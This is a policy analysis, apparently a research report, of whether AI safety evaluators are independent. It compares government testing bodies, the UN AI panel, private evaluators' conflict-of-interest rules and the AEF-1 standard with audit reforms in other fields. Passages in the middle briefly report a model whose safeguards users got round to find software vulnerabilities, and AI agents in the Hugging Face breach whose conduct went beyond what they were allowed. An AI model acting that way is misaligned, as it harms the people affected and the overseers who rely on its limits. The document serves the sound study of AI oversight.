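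The two charges can both be true of the same company. Anthropic could soften a rule until it fits its own practices, then benefit when others have to comply. Its proposal that governments be able to block releases is a better test than California was, because that power could seriously harm Anthropic's business. The charges would become much more plausible if Anthropic sought a threshold that caught smaller competitors, or resisted a government's attempt to delay one of its own models. They would weaken considerably if Anthropic accepted such a delay while its rivals kept releasing models.

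## The independence of government testing bodies and international expert panels

Governments fund their testing bodies from taxes, so no developer can cut off their funding. But a testing body may still need a developer's consent to examine a model, and it answers to politicians who often want AI companies to invest in their country.

### Three public bodies compared

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. None of the three has the legal separation from government that many central banks have.

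| | UK institute | CAISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | A share of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Legal power to demand it |
| Publication | Limited by what it agrees with developers | Limited by what it agrees with developers | Limited by a duty to protect trade secrets |
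| Answers to | DSIT ministers | The Commerce Secretary | The European Commissioners |

The UK institute has the most secure budget on paper. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to maintain its existing operations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million, which would raise the institute's yearly budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027. But DSIT describes its figures as a guide and may move money away from work that disappoints it. Ministers also decide how to redeploy money that becomes available during the year, according to DSIT's spending estimate for 2026/27. A minister who disliked the institute's findings could probably shrink it without a new law.

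Pay is a problem for all three. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. That is high for the civil service but roughly a third of the $550,000 that a commenter on Carlsmith's post attributed to mid-level Anthropic staff. US federal scientists can rarely earn much more than $200,000. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it needs lawyers and policy officials as well as people who can test a model. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that understaffed regulators come to rely on the companies they oversee for information and even staff. His examples include the US aviation regulator, which let Boeing certify much of its own work before the 737 MAX disasters.

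### What public testers need from developers and evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute made its case for public testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025. It argued that an outside tester without conflicts of interest can choose which risks to examine, and that a government tester can also draw on national security information that private evaluators lack. It considered the science too young to claim that it could certify a model as safe. It also described independent evaluators as constructive partners to developers. Partnership is a sensible way to get problems fixed, but a partner has more to lose from a quarrel with a developer than an inspector with legal powers does.

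Developers' control over timing affects how much the institute can learn. The institute said its automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and a standard round with some manual work took another week or two. The most thorough tests, in which outside experts might attack the model's safeguards or researchers might measure how much it helps people do something dangerous, could take several weeks. If a developer hands over a model ten days before release, the institute can complete only the lighter tests, even if it is free to report the results.

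The institute has also had to be careful about what it publishes. When it reported test results for several companies' models in May 2024, it identified the models by colour instead of by name, so readers learned that some safeguards were easy to break but not whose they were. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A government that values voluntary access has some reason to go slowly on rules that developers dislike, since those developers could stop cooperating.

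Public bodies also buy expertise from evaluators. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. METR says its contract with the AI Office is a small part of its income, but it does not publish the amount of that contract or of its funding from the UK institute. It has so many private donors that it could probably afford to lose both. The harder problem is that if the UK institute or the AI Office ever had to assess METR's methods, it would be judging a body it funds.

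The AI Office can also get advice from a scientific panel of up to 60 members. Under the European Commission's (2025) rules, these experts should be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Their tasks include advising on models' capabilities and on which models pose systemic risk, according to the Commission's call for applicants. An earlier EU expert group on AI ethics had no such rule. Von Knebel recounts that only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and that it dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens in favour of what industry representatives called a "positive vision". The new rule should prevent a repeat, although it does not stop an expert from hoping for a job at a developer later.

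### Company money in the Alignment Project

The UK institute accepts company money for one of its programmes, the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By February 2026 it had £27 million, of which OpenAI had pledged £5.6 million, and Microsoft had joined the coalition.

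The institute selects the projects with help from outside experts, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which ones won. This is a better arrangement than OpenAI's own grants for research on teenagers, where the company's staff help choose the recipients. OpenAI's pledge was about a fifth of the fund, so the institute would have to find another donor or run a smaller programme if the company did not give again. The pledge is less than a tenth of the institute's own budget for 2025/26, so the money is unlikely to affect how the institute tests OpenAI's models.

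In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a larger gift, promising up to £200 million in free model use to the government's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, though the two figures are not directly comparable because free use costs a developer much less to supply than its list price. The lab does not test the companies' models, but building it around their products gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

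### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982, the US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. That share came to billions of dollars a year, and strict safety inspections could slow the drilling that produced it.

Some of the agency's staff were also too close to the industry. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees in a revenue office had accepted gifts from oil companies and partied with the companies' staff. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil escaped for nearly three months.

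In May 2010 the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service split into three. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. All three stayed in the Interior Department, under the same secretary.

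In the volume edited by Carpenter and Moss, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputed the common view that capture by oil companies caused the disaster. He argued that presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted more offshore oil, and that the agency largely gave them what they asked for. If he is right, the problem would have been solved neither by banning gifts from oil companies nor by splitting the agency while leaving all the parts under a secretary who wanted more drilling.

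The AI bodies have a milder version of the same conflict. DSIT reported in its 2025/26 accounts that it had set up a Sovereign AI Unit, backed by up to £500 million, and designated AI growth zones. The Treasury then announced another £60 million to invest directly in British AI companies, alongside the new money for the institute. The institute collects no revenue from the companies it tests and cannot stop a release, so it has less opportunity than the oil regulator had to trade safety for income. But its ministers could still find it very inconvenient if it issued a damning report on a company they had just courted.

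CAISI has a more explicit conflict of interest. The Commerce Department gave the body its current name in June 2025 and asked it both to test AI systems and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in an American model, it gives foreign governments an argument for regulating that model.

### Political pressure on public testers

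Politicians can influence a testing body by changing what it studies. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement introduced a partnership between the government and Anthropic. Even if nobody alters a result, the institute will not report problems it no longer looks for. The government could fairly reply that a small body should concentrate on the gravest dangers and that elected ministers should set its priorities, but this would not justify interfering with its findings.

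Staff can also link a testing body to ministers. According to *AI Security Institute*, an encyclopedia entry, the institute's interim director in early 2026 was a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister on AI. Knowing the test results may have improved her advice, but an outsider could reasonably ask whether someone in both jobs would publish findings that embarrassed the prime minister.

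CAISI's publications show how politics can affect which models a government body reports on. In September 2025 it published a detailed, critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI had a practical reason for testing DeepSeek, since anyone can download its models without permission, and the evaluation may have been entirely accurate. But a body that writes at length about Chinese models and much less about American ones will leave readers with a lopsided view.

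In June 2026 the US government also acted forcefully against an American developer. After a report that users could get round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and use it to find software vulnerabilities, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the system. Anthropic disputed the report but disabled its models worldwide. The news outlet Rudaw reported that the department lifted the order on 30 June, after the company added safeguards and worked with federal agencies.

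This is strong evidence that developers do not simply control their overseers in Washington, but it does not show that government testing is independent. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and officials imposed and withdrew it at their discretion. If CAISI had concluded that the model was safe enough, it would have contradicted its own secretary. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that former government evaluators were among those with the opposite worry, that the two companies wanted to set the terms of their own safety rules.

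### The UN scientific panel and its donors

An international panel should be harder for any single government to control. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks every year. Its 40 members serve until February 2029. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies.

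In September 2026 Byline Times, a British investigative newspaper, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). The newspaper had made a similar charge about the body that became the UK institute (Byline Times, 2023, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*).

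Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, is co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The first backers of LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI systems, included Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, both linked to Anthropic by investment. Other members have more direct ties to AI companies. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft, both of whom the EU's rule would keep off its own panel.

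These are conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense, and the UN was right to acknowledge them, but it is less clear whether they changed anything the panel wrote. Its first short brief, in September, concerned the Hugging Face breach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the breach mainly as a fault in the model, when OpenAI had built the system, set its goal and failed to secure it. They wanted more about the company's legal liability. But the brief does discuss liability, and it attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. A donor with Anthropic shares would also have had little reason to protect OpenAI. The panel's emphasis more probably reflects what its members study. The panel also drew partly on METR's investigation, which took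 a similar technical approach.

### The panel's rules

A UN official told reporters that the resolution establishing the UN's AI panel requires safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal, which summarises public meetings. But governments could not agree on detailed principles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former UN negotiator, says the resolution did not even establish how the panel would adopt its working methods. For the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states sets such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

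By July 2026 the panel had named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that it had not published how much each gave, on what conditions, or any declarations of its members' interests. They said plainly that this was not evidence of capture. Other bodies vary in how much they reveal:

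- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to follow the first example, with rules about when a member must step aside. They disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and EU grants support their laboratory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a different safeguard, limiting each working group to three experts with industry ties. The limit would keep some inside knowledge while preventing company employees from dominating a chapter.

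Neither proposal would fix the panel's dependence on companies for evidence. The panel warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet Tucker and colleagues found that the report's claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them. Forty experts with no financial ties would have much the same difficulty, because the panel cannot order companies to disclose information.

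### States as a source of bias

Government ties, like company ties, are a problem for the panel's independence. Governments appoint its members, provide most of the money from its named funders and receive its reports on a diplomatic timetable. Ukraine's representative said his country abstained from the vote on the members because the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records his warning of a potential conflict of interest. A rule that covered only ties to AI companies would miss such links.

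The United States opposed the panel altogether. The Inquirer reported that the US representative said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection as "nontransparent". The panel has no regulatory authority, but some of the criticism resembles Tucker and colleagues' complaint. American opposition could weaken the panel's work, because most leading developers are American and the US government could share test results that the panel cannot get elsewhere.

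The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is an example of closer state control. Governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, which can soften the wording but makes it hard for them to disown the science later. Tucker and colleagues could not establish whether states will filter the AI panel's reports similarly. They suggest funding the AI panel from pooled contributions, so that no government pays for a particular report, and separating its scientists from the UN office that houses its secretariat, because that office has its own policies to promote.

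States have limited the panel's work to non-military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the negotiations, included this limit, and the final resolution kept it. The panel can therefore examine the risks of using a company's model in a hospital, but not the risks of using the same model in military operations.

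## Conflict-of-interest rules and what they miss

Several private evaluators already publish rules of the kind that Tucker and colleagues want from the UN panel. These rules rely on four tools. Suppose an evaluator is about to test a developer's model, and one member of the team owns shares in that developer. From the weakest tool to the strongest, the evaluator could:

1. disclose the shares in its report, so that readers can take them into account;
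2. recuse the shareholder, who then does other work until the assessment is over;
3. require divestment, which means that the shareholder sells;
4. prohibit the tie, by employing nobody who owns shares in a developer.

Disclosure takes only a sentence, but a staff member who owns shares in the company still helps decide how to word an awkward finding. Recusal removes the shareholder from that decision, though a small evaluator may have nobody else with the right skills. Divestment ends the financial interest and keeps the person's expertise, but it works only if they are allowed to sell. Prohibition is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but the evaluator loses the most staff or donors under it.

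### How four evaluators combine the tools

METR tries to remove conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. It counts a tie as a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew about it would trust the assessment less. Such a general test can catch ties that nobody thought to list. But METR's own staff have to guess what the outsider would think, and they may be friends of the colleague concerned. METR refuses all money from developers or their employees, so those cases require no judgement.

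Apollo Research has published four rules. It bans payment by result, bans miscellaneous grants, recuses staff with a financial interest, and refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results. The last rule could matter when a developer wants to quote a finding in its own announcement. Apollo has published only some details of its policy, and these do not cover whether the hope of a job counts as a financial interest.

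Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated in November 2026, gives readers more to check. Transluce owns no shares in developers. It recuses people from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. It allows paid evaluations but had not yet done any. It also publishes how much of its revenue comes from developers and their staff. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave nothing, but their employees supplied 6% and 32% of revenue respectively, all as unrestricted donations that METR would have refused.

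Transluce's recusal policy does not define a "significant" interest. Both the people who carry out an evaluation and those who oversee it must report their conflicts, but the minimum rule on recusal mentions only those who carry it out. A senior manager with shares in OpenAI could therefore stay in charge of an OpenAI evaluation, although Transluce might well choose to remove them.

SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no payment from others, and it discloses in its public reports which companies paid. Developers can mark confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. Where publication is appropriate, SecureBio issues its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers do not have to rely on the company's account of the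 results.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

METR, Transluce and SecureBio all rely on disclosure for at least some ties, but an experiment suggests that disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to guess the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value to the guessers. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the guessers about the incentive for high guesses.

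Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers did not know of the conflict and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew of the conflict allowed for it, but not by enough, so they still guessed higher than those who did not know. Advisers may have exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. They may also have felt that a guesser who had been warned was responsible for the result.

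Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Expert readers may also fail to adjust for disclosed conflicts. In a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, published in 2019, reviewers who saw the authors' declarations of interest rated manuscripts about the same as reviewers who did not.

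In the most encouraging result, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they had to disclose it.

Unlike the students in the jar experiment, evaluators publish their methods and will need their reputations for the next report. Other researchers can also sometimes repeat their tests. Evaluators are therefore less likely to exaggerate just because they have disclosed a tie. But the finding about readers probably applies here too, because someone who learns that an evaluator has a tie to a developer doesn't know how far to adjust the evaluator's estimate of risk. Disclosure may do more good before an assessment starts. Transluce must publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from Anthropic's staff, which gives it a reason to look for other donors.

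### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the field's main attempt at a common standard for outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The evaluators wrote the rules they now follow. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, SecureBio helped develop the standard, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff also contributed.

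Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes several of the requirements, and SecureBio describes how it meets others. Those on independence include:

| Subject | What an evaluator has to do |
|---|---|
| Control | Be free of organisational or financial control by the developer whose system it evaluates |
| Payment | Refuse funding that depends on the results |
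| Policy | Publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it |
| Ownership | Disclose relevant shareholdings, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator |
| Employment | State whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor |
| Editorial freedom | Choose its own methods and control the analysis and the writing |
| Disclosure | Clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation |

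AEF-1 prohibits certain control and payment arrangements. For shares and jobs it relies on disclosure, so an evaluator can keep a conflicted person on the team as long as it reports the conflict.

Bak-Coleman complains that the AEF-1 standard runs to about 19 pages, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about one. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are to the evaluators' own work. He sees no sign that its writers used the large body of research on conflicts of interest in medicine and other fields. The length is a minor fault, since AEF-1 also covers access and methods. His complaint about the missing research is more serious, because other fields have already dealt with most of the gaps he found.

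People involved in the Forum had contacted Bak-Coleman after his first essay and pointed him to AEF-1. The Forum never presented the standard as complete, and acknowledged in its September open letter on embedded evaluators that "far more work will be necessary". In the same letter, it named three early adopters of AEF-1: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and SecureBio's assessment principles. All three came from organisations that had helped write the standard.

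### Past employers and job offers

The checklist that accompanies AEF-1 asks whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone can truthfully answer no if they left the developer last month, just finished a consulting contract or are considering a job offer. Scientific journals also count past interests. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. The medical editors' standard form covers the previous 36 months.

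Bak-Coleman found two people whose earlier work for OpenAI would count under such a rule. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in its May 2026 report on four developers, including OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report does not show his recent job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI being used to persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated the same model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so his work for OpenAI would fall well within *PNAS*'s four-year window.

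Nothing in either case suggests that the researcher was lenient towards OpenAI. Both men describe their work for the company on their own websites, so neither was hiding it. But someone reading only the evaluation would have to look up each author to find out, and a sentence in each report would have made that unnecessary.

The third case is more troubling because it concerns a future employer. According to Bak-Coleman, one of the evaluators on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist had no question about them.

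METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but it was of limited use in this report. Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence, so readers depended on METR's evaluators to judge what it meant, and one of those evaluators might soon have been working for Anthropic. That person may have had little influence on the conclusions, or may have been especially strict, but readers cannot tell.

The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires anyone on an audit team who is seeking or discussing a job with the client to report it promptly and stop working on the audit until they have turned down the offer or stopped pursuing the job. A small evaluator might struggle if it lost an expert halfway through an assessment. It could at least keep that person out of disputes over redactions and decisions about the final wording, where leniency would be hardest for outsiders to see.

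AEF-1's general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts already seems to cover job talks and recent employment, and METR may have disclosed the talks for this reason. But people who fill in a checklist tend to disclose only what it asks about. The Forum could close much of the gap by asking about the past four years and about any current discussion of a job. A cooling-off period would still be necessary for evaluators who start discussing a job only after the report is out.

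### A competitor's stake

AEF-1's rule on control applies only to the developer whose system is being evaluated. As Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and Anthropic could control one that assesses OpenAI, without breaking the rule. AEF-1 would require the evaluators to disclose a competitor's shares but would not stop them from doing the evaluations.

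Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1. Bak-Coleman does not establish that Anthropic has kept the shares, and he notes that the public announcements do not show whether it has any control over Goodfire. A small stake with no board seat would matter much less than a large one with a veto over company decisions, so Goodfire could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing the terms of the investment.

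Anthropic's own conditions for independent evaluators address the reverse tie by barring evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. The Forum's open letter goes a little further than AEF-1 by asking that frontier companies in general not own or govern embedded evaluators. Either rule would probably allow a minority stake like Anthropic's.

Medicine has a more useful model. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines on which treatments doctors should use. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if it makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. The member can discuss the affected recommendations but cannot vote on them. If OpenAI and Goodfire adopted a similar rule, Goodfire could still report what it found inside OpenAI's models, but an evaluator in which no rival holds a stake would judge what the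 findings meant for safety. OpenAI would still benefit from Goodfire's skills, and Goodfire would have less opportunity to favour OpenAI or a rival.

Transluce's donations raise the same question on a smaller scale. It is assessing OpenAI, and in 2025 it received more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding with its results, including money from employees of the assessed developer's immediate competitors. The OpenAI report should therefore disclose these donations, even though no single donor controls Transluce.

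### Relatives, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman uses an invented example to show how many ties AEF-1's specific questions miss. A brother and sister start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluator funded by a charity that the company's first investor runs. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job.

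The standard considers direct shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant, and Transluce's recusal rule is limited to the same relatives. This limit is sensible for shares, because couples, unlike adult siblings, usually share their wealth. It works less well for jobs, because an evaluator whose sister runs a safety team at Anthropic may care far more about that sister's career than about a few thousand dollars of stock. US securities rules for auditors consider only this narrow group for most shareholdings, but they also cover parents, siblings and adult children who hold accounting or financial oversight jobs at the client.

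Friendship is harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the legal standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

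A strict version of this standard could disqualify much of this small field, including people with no particular wish to help Anthropic. A looser rule would still be worth having. Staff could report close relationships privately to a manager, who would keep them away from the work of a friend or former partner. The evaluator could then publish how many people it had recused without exposing anyone's private life. It would be simpler still for METR to move out of a building that developers' staff also use, though it might lose useful conversations.

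Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's funders hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's figures help a little, but they count a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when they gave the money. Suppose an Anthropic engineer gives $1 million in May, resigns in June and gives another $1 million in July. Only the first gift counts towards the published percentage, although the engineer may own just as many shares in July. Early investors who never worked for a developer do not count at all. Evaluators could ask every large donor whether AI shares make up a substantial part of their wealth, and publish the answer as a range to protect the donor's privacy.

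### The next invitation

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address how the hope of future access might influence a current evaluation. No list of questions could do much about this, because nearly every evaluator of unreleased models hopes the developer will let it return, and so would give the same answer.

Recusal, divestment and rotation also do little about an evaluator's need for access to the developer's systems. Recusal works when one person has a conflict and a colleague can take over, but here the whole organisation has the same interest. Divestment doesn't help because an evaluator cannot sell its need for access as it could sell shares. It could promise never to assess the same developer twice, but then it could not use what its staff had learned about the company's systems, and each new evaluator would be easier to mislead. As long as the developer decides who comes back,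 a harsh report could cost an evaluator its access, even if it has no shares, industry donors or friends at the company.

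## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer can punish a harsh report by choosing a different evaluator next time. Several reformers want to give that choice to an outside body, which in most of their designs would also pay the evaluator. A simple calculation shows how this could change an evaluator's incentives.

### When an honest report pays

Suppose an evaluator cares only about money and has found a serious problem with a model. If it reports the problem, it expects to lose business worth R. If it hides the problem, there is a probability p that someone exposes the false report, which would cost the evaluator L in lost clients, fines and reputation. The evaluator reports honestly when

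pL > R

An evaluator might earn $1 million a year from a developer and expect the work to continue for five years. If an unfavourable report raises its chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points, the expected loss of revenue, R, is $1 million × 0.5 × 5 = $2.5 million. If dishonesty has a 10% chance of being exposed, the loss from exposure, L, must exceed $25 million for honesty to be more profitable.

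Many evaluators are too small to lose that much. If an evaluator's whole business is worth $10 million, p must be above 25% to keep the evaluator honest. A firm the size of Accenture has far more to lose, which is one argument for using large firms.

Different reforms change different parts of the calculation:

| Reform | Effect | Honesty pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | R is $2.5 million and p is 10% | $25 million |
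| The contract guarantees the first two years of work whatever the findings | R falls to $1.5 million | $15 million |
| An outside body assigns the work, so a harsh report raises the chance of losing it by only 5 points | R falls to $250,000 | $2.5 million |
| A second team repeats enough evaluations to raise the chance of exposure to 25% | p rises to 25% | $10 million |

The threat of a ban raises L itself. An evaluator that earns $3 million a year would lose $30 million in profit from a ten-year ban, which is enough to keep it honest even without the other reforms.

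Real evaluators also care about the truth and about their colleagues' opinion, so many would report honestly even when it cost them money. But the calculation overstates how well penalties deter dishonesty, because hardly anyone would notice if an evaluator softened a sentence or dropped an awkward lead. Repeat tests and heavy fines do little to prevent this, so reducing R is probably the most valuable change. For METR, which takes no fees, R consists mainly of future access, so a new payment system alone would not reduce it.

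### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on such reforms comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required many heavily polluting plants to hire auditors, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a typical plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

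The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
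4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

At plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

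The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants faced the harshest penalties, such as losing their electricity supply. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

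Random assignment and fixed pay reduced R, since a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. The repeat readings increased p. The higher fee probably increased L, because an auditor dropped from the scheme would lose better-paid work. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test these parts separately, so every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep choosing lenient ones. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still report whatever the plant wanted.

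The results give some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, although something else might have changed at the same time. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the new system seems to have changed how auditors behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

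An AI fund could copy the accuracy bonus by paying evaluators extra for results that a second team can reproduce. The AI Evaluator Forum opposes any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, but this bonus would not reward favourable results over unfavourable ones.

Repeat checks would be harder in AI. A second team can use the same equipment to measure sulphur dioxide again, or rerun a test of whether a model writes working attack code, but it can't so easily repeat a judgement such as METR's that little stands in the way of faster AI research at Anthropic. The developer would also have to give the second team the same access as the first. Gujarat's plants cleaned up because accurate reports could lead to penalties. If nobody can penalise a developer, better evaluations may have less effect on what it does.

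### US audit reform after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). If Andersen expected those fees every year, R is $130 million under the earlier example's assumptions. With p at 10%, honesty is then more profitable if L exceeds $1.3 billion.

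Andersen took in about $9 billion a year worldwide, so exposure could cost it far more than that, and the scandal did destroy the firm. Andersen as a whole therefore had a financial reason to be honest, but the careers of the partners who handled Enron depended heavily on that one client. A rule that gives an evaluating organisation good incentives can fail in the same way if the people who write the report have bad ones. Fining individuals would help, as would paying staff in ways that don't depend on keeping a particular developer as a client.

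Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, to choose the auditor. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but the final law did not require it.

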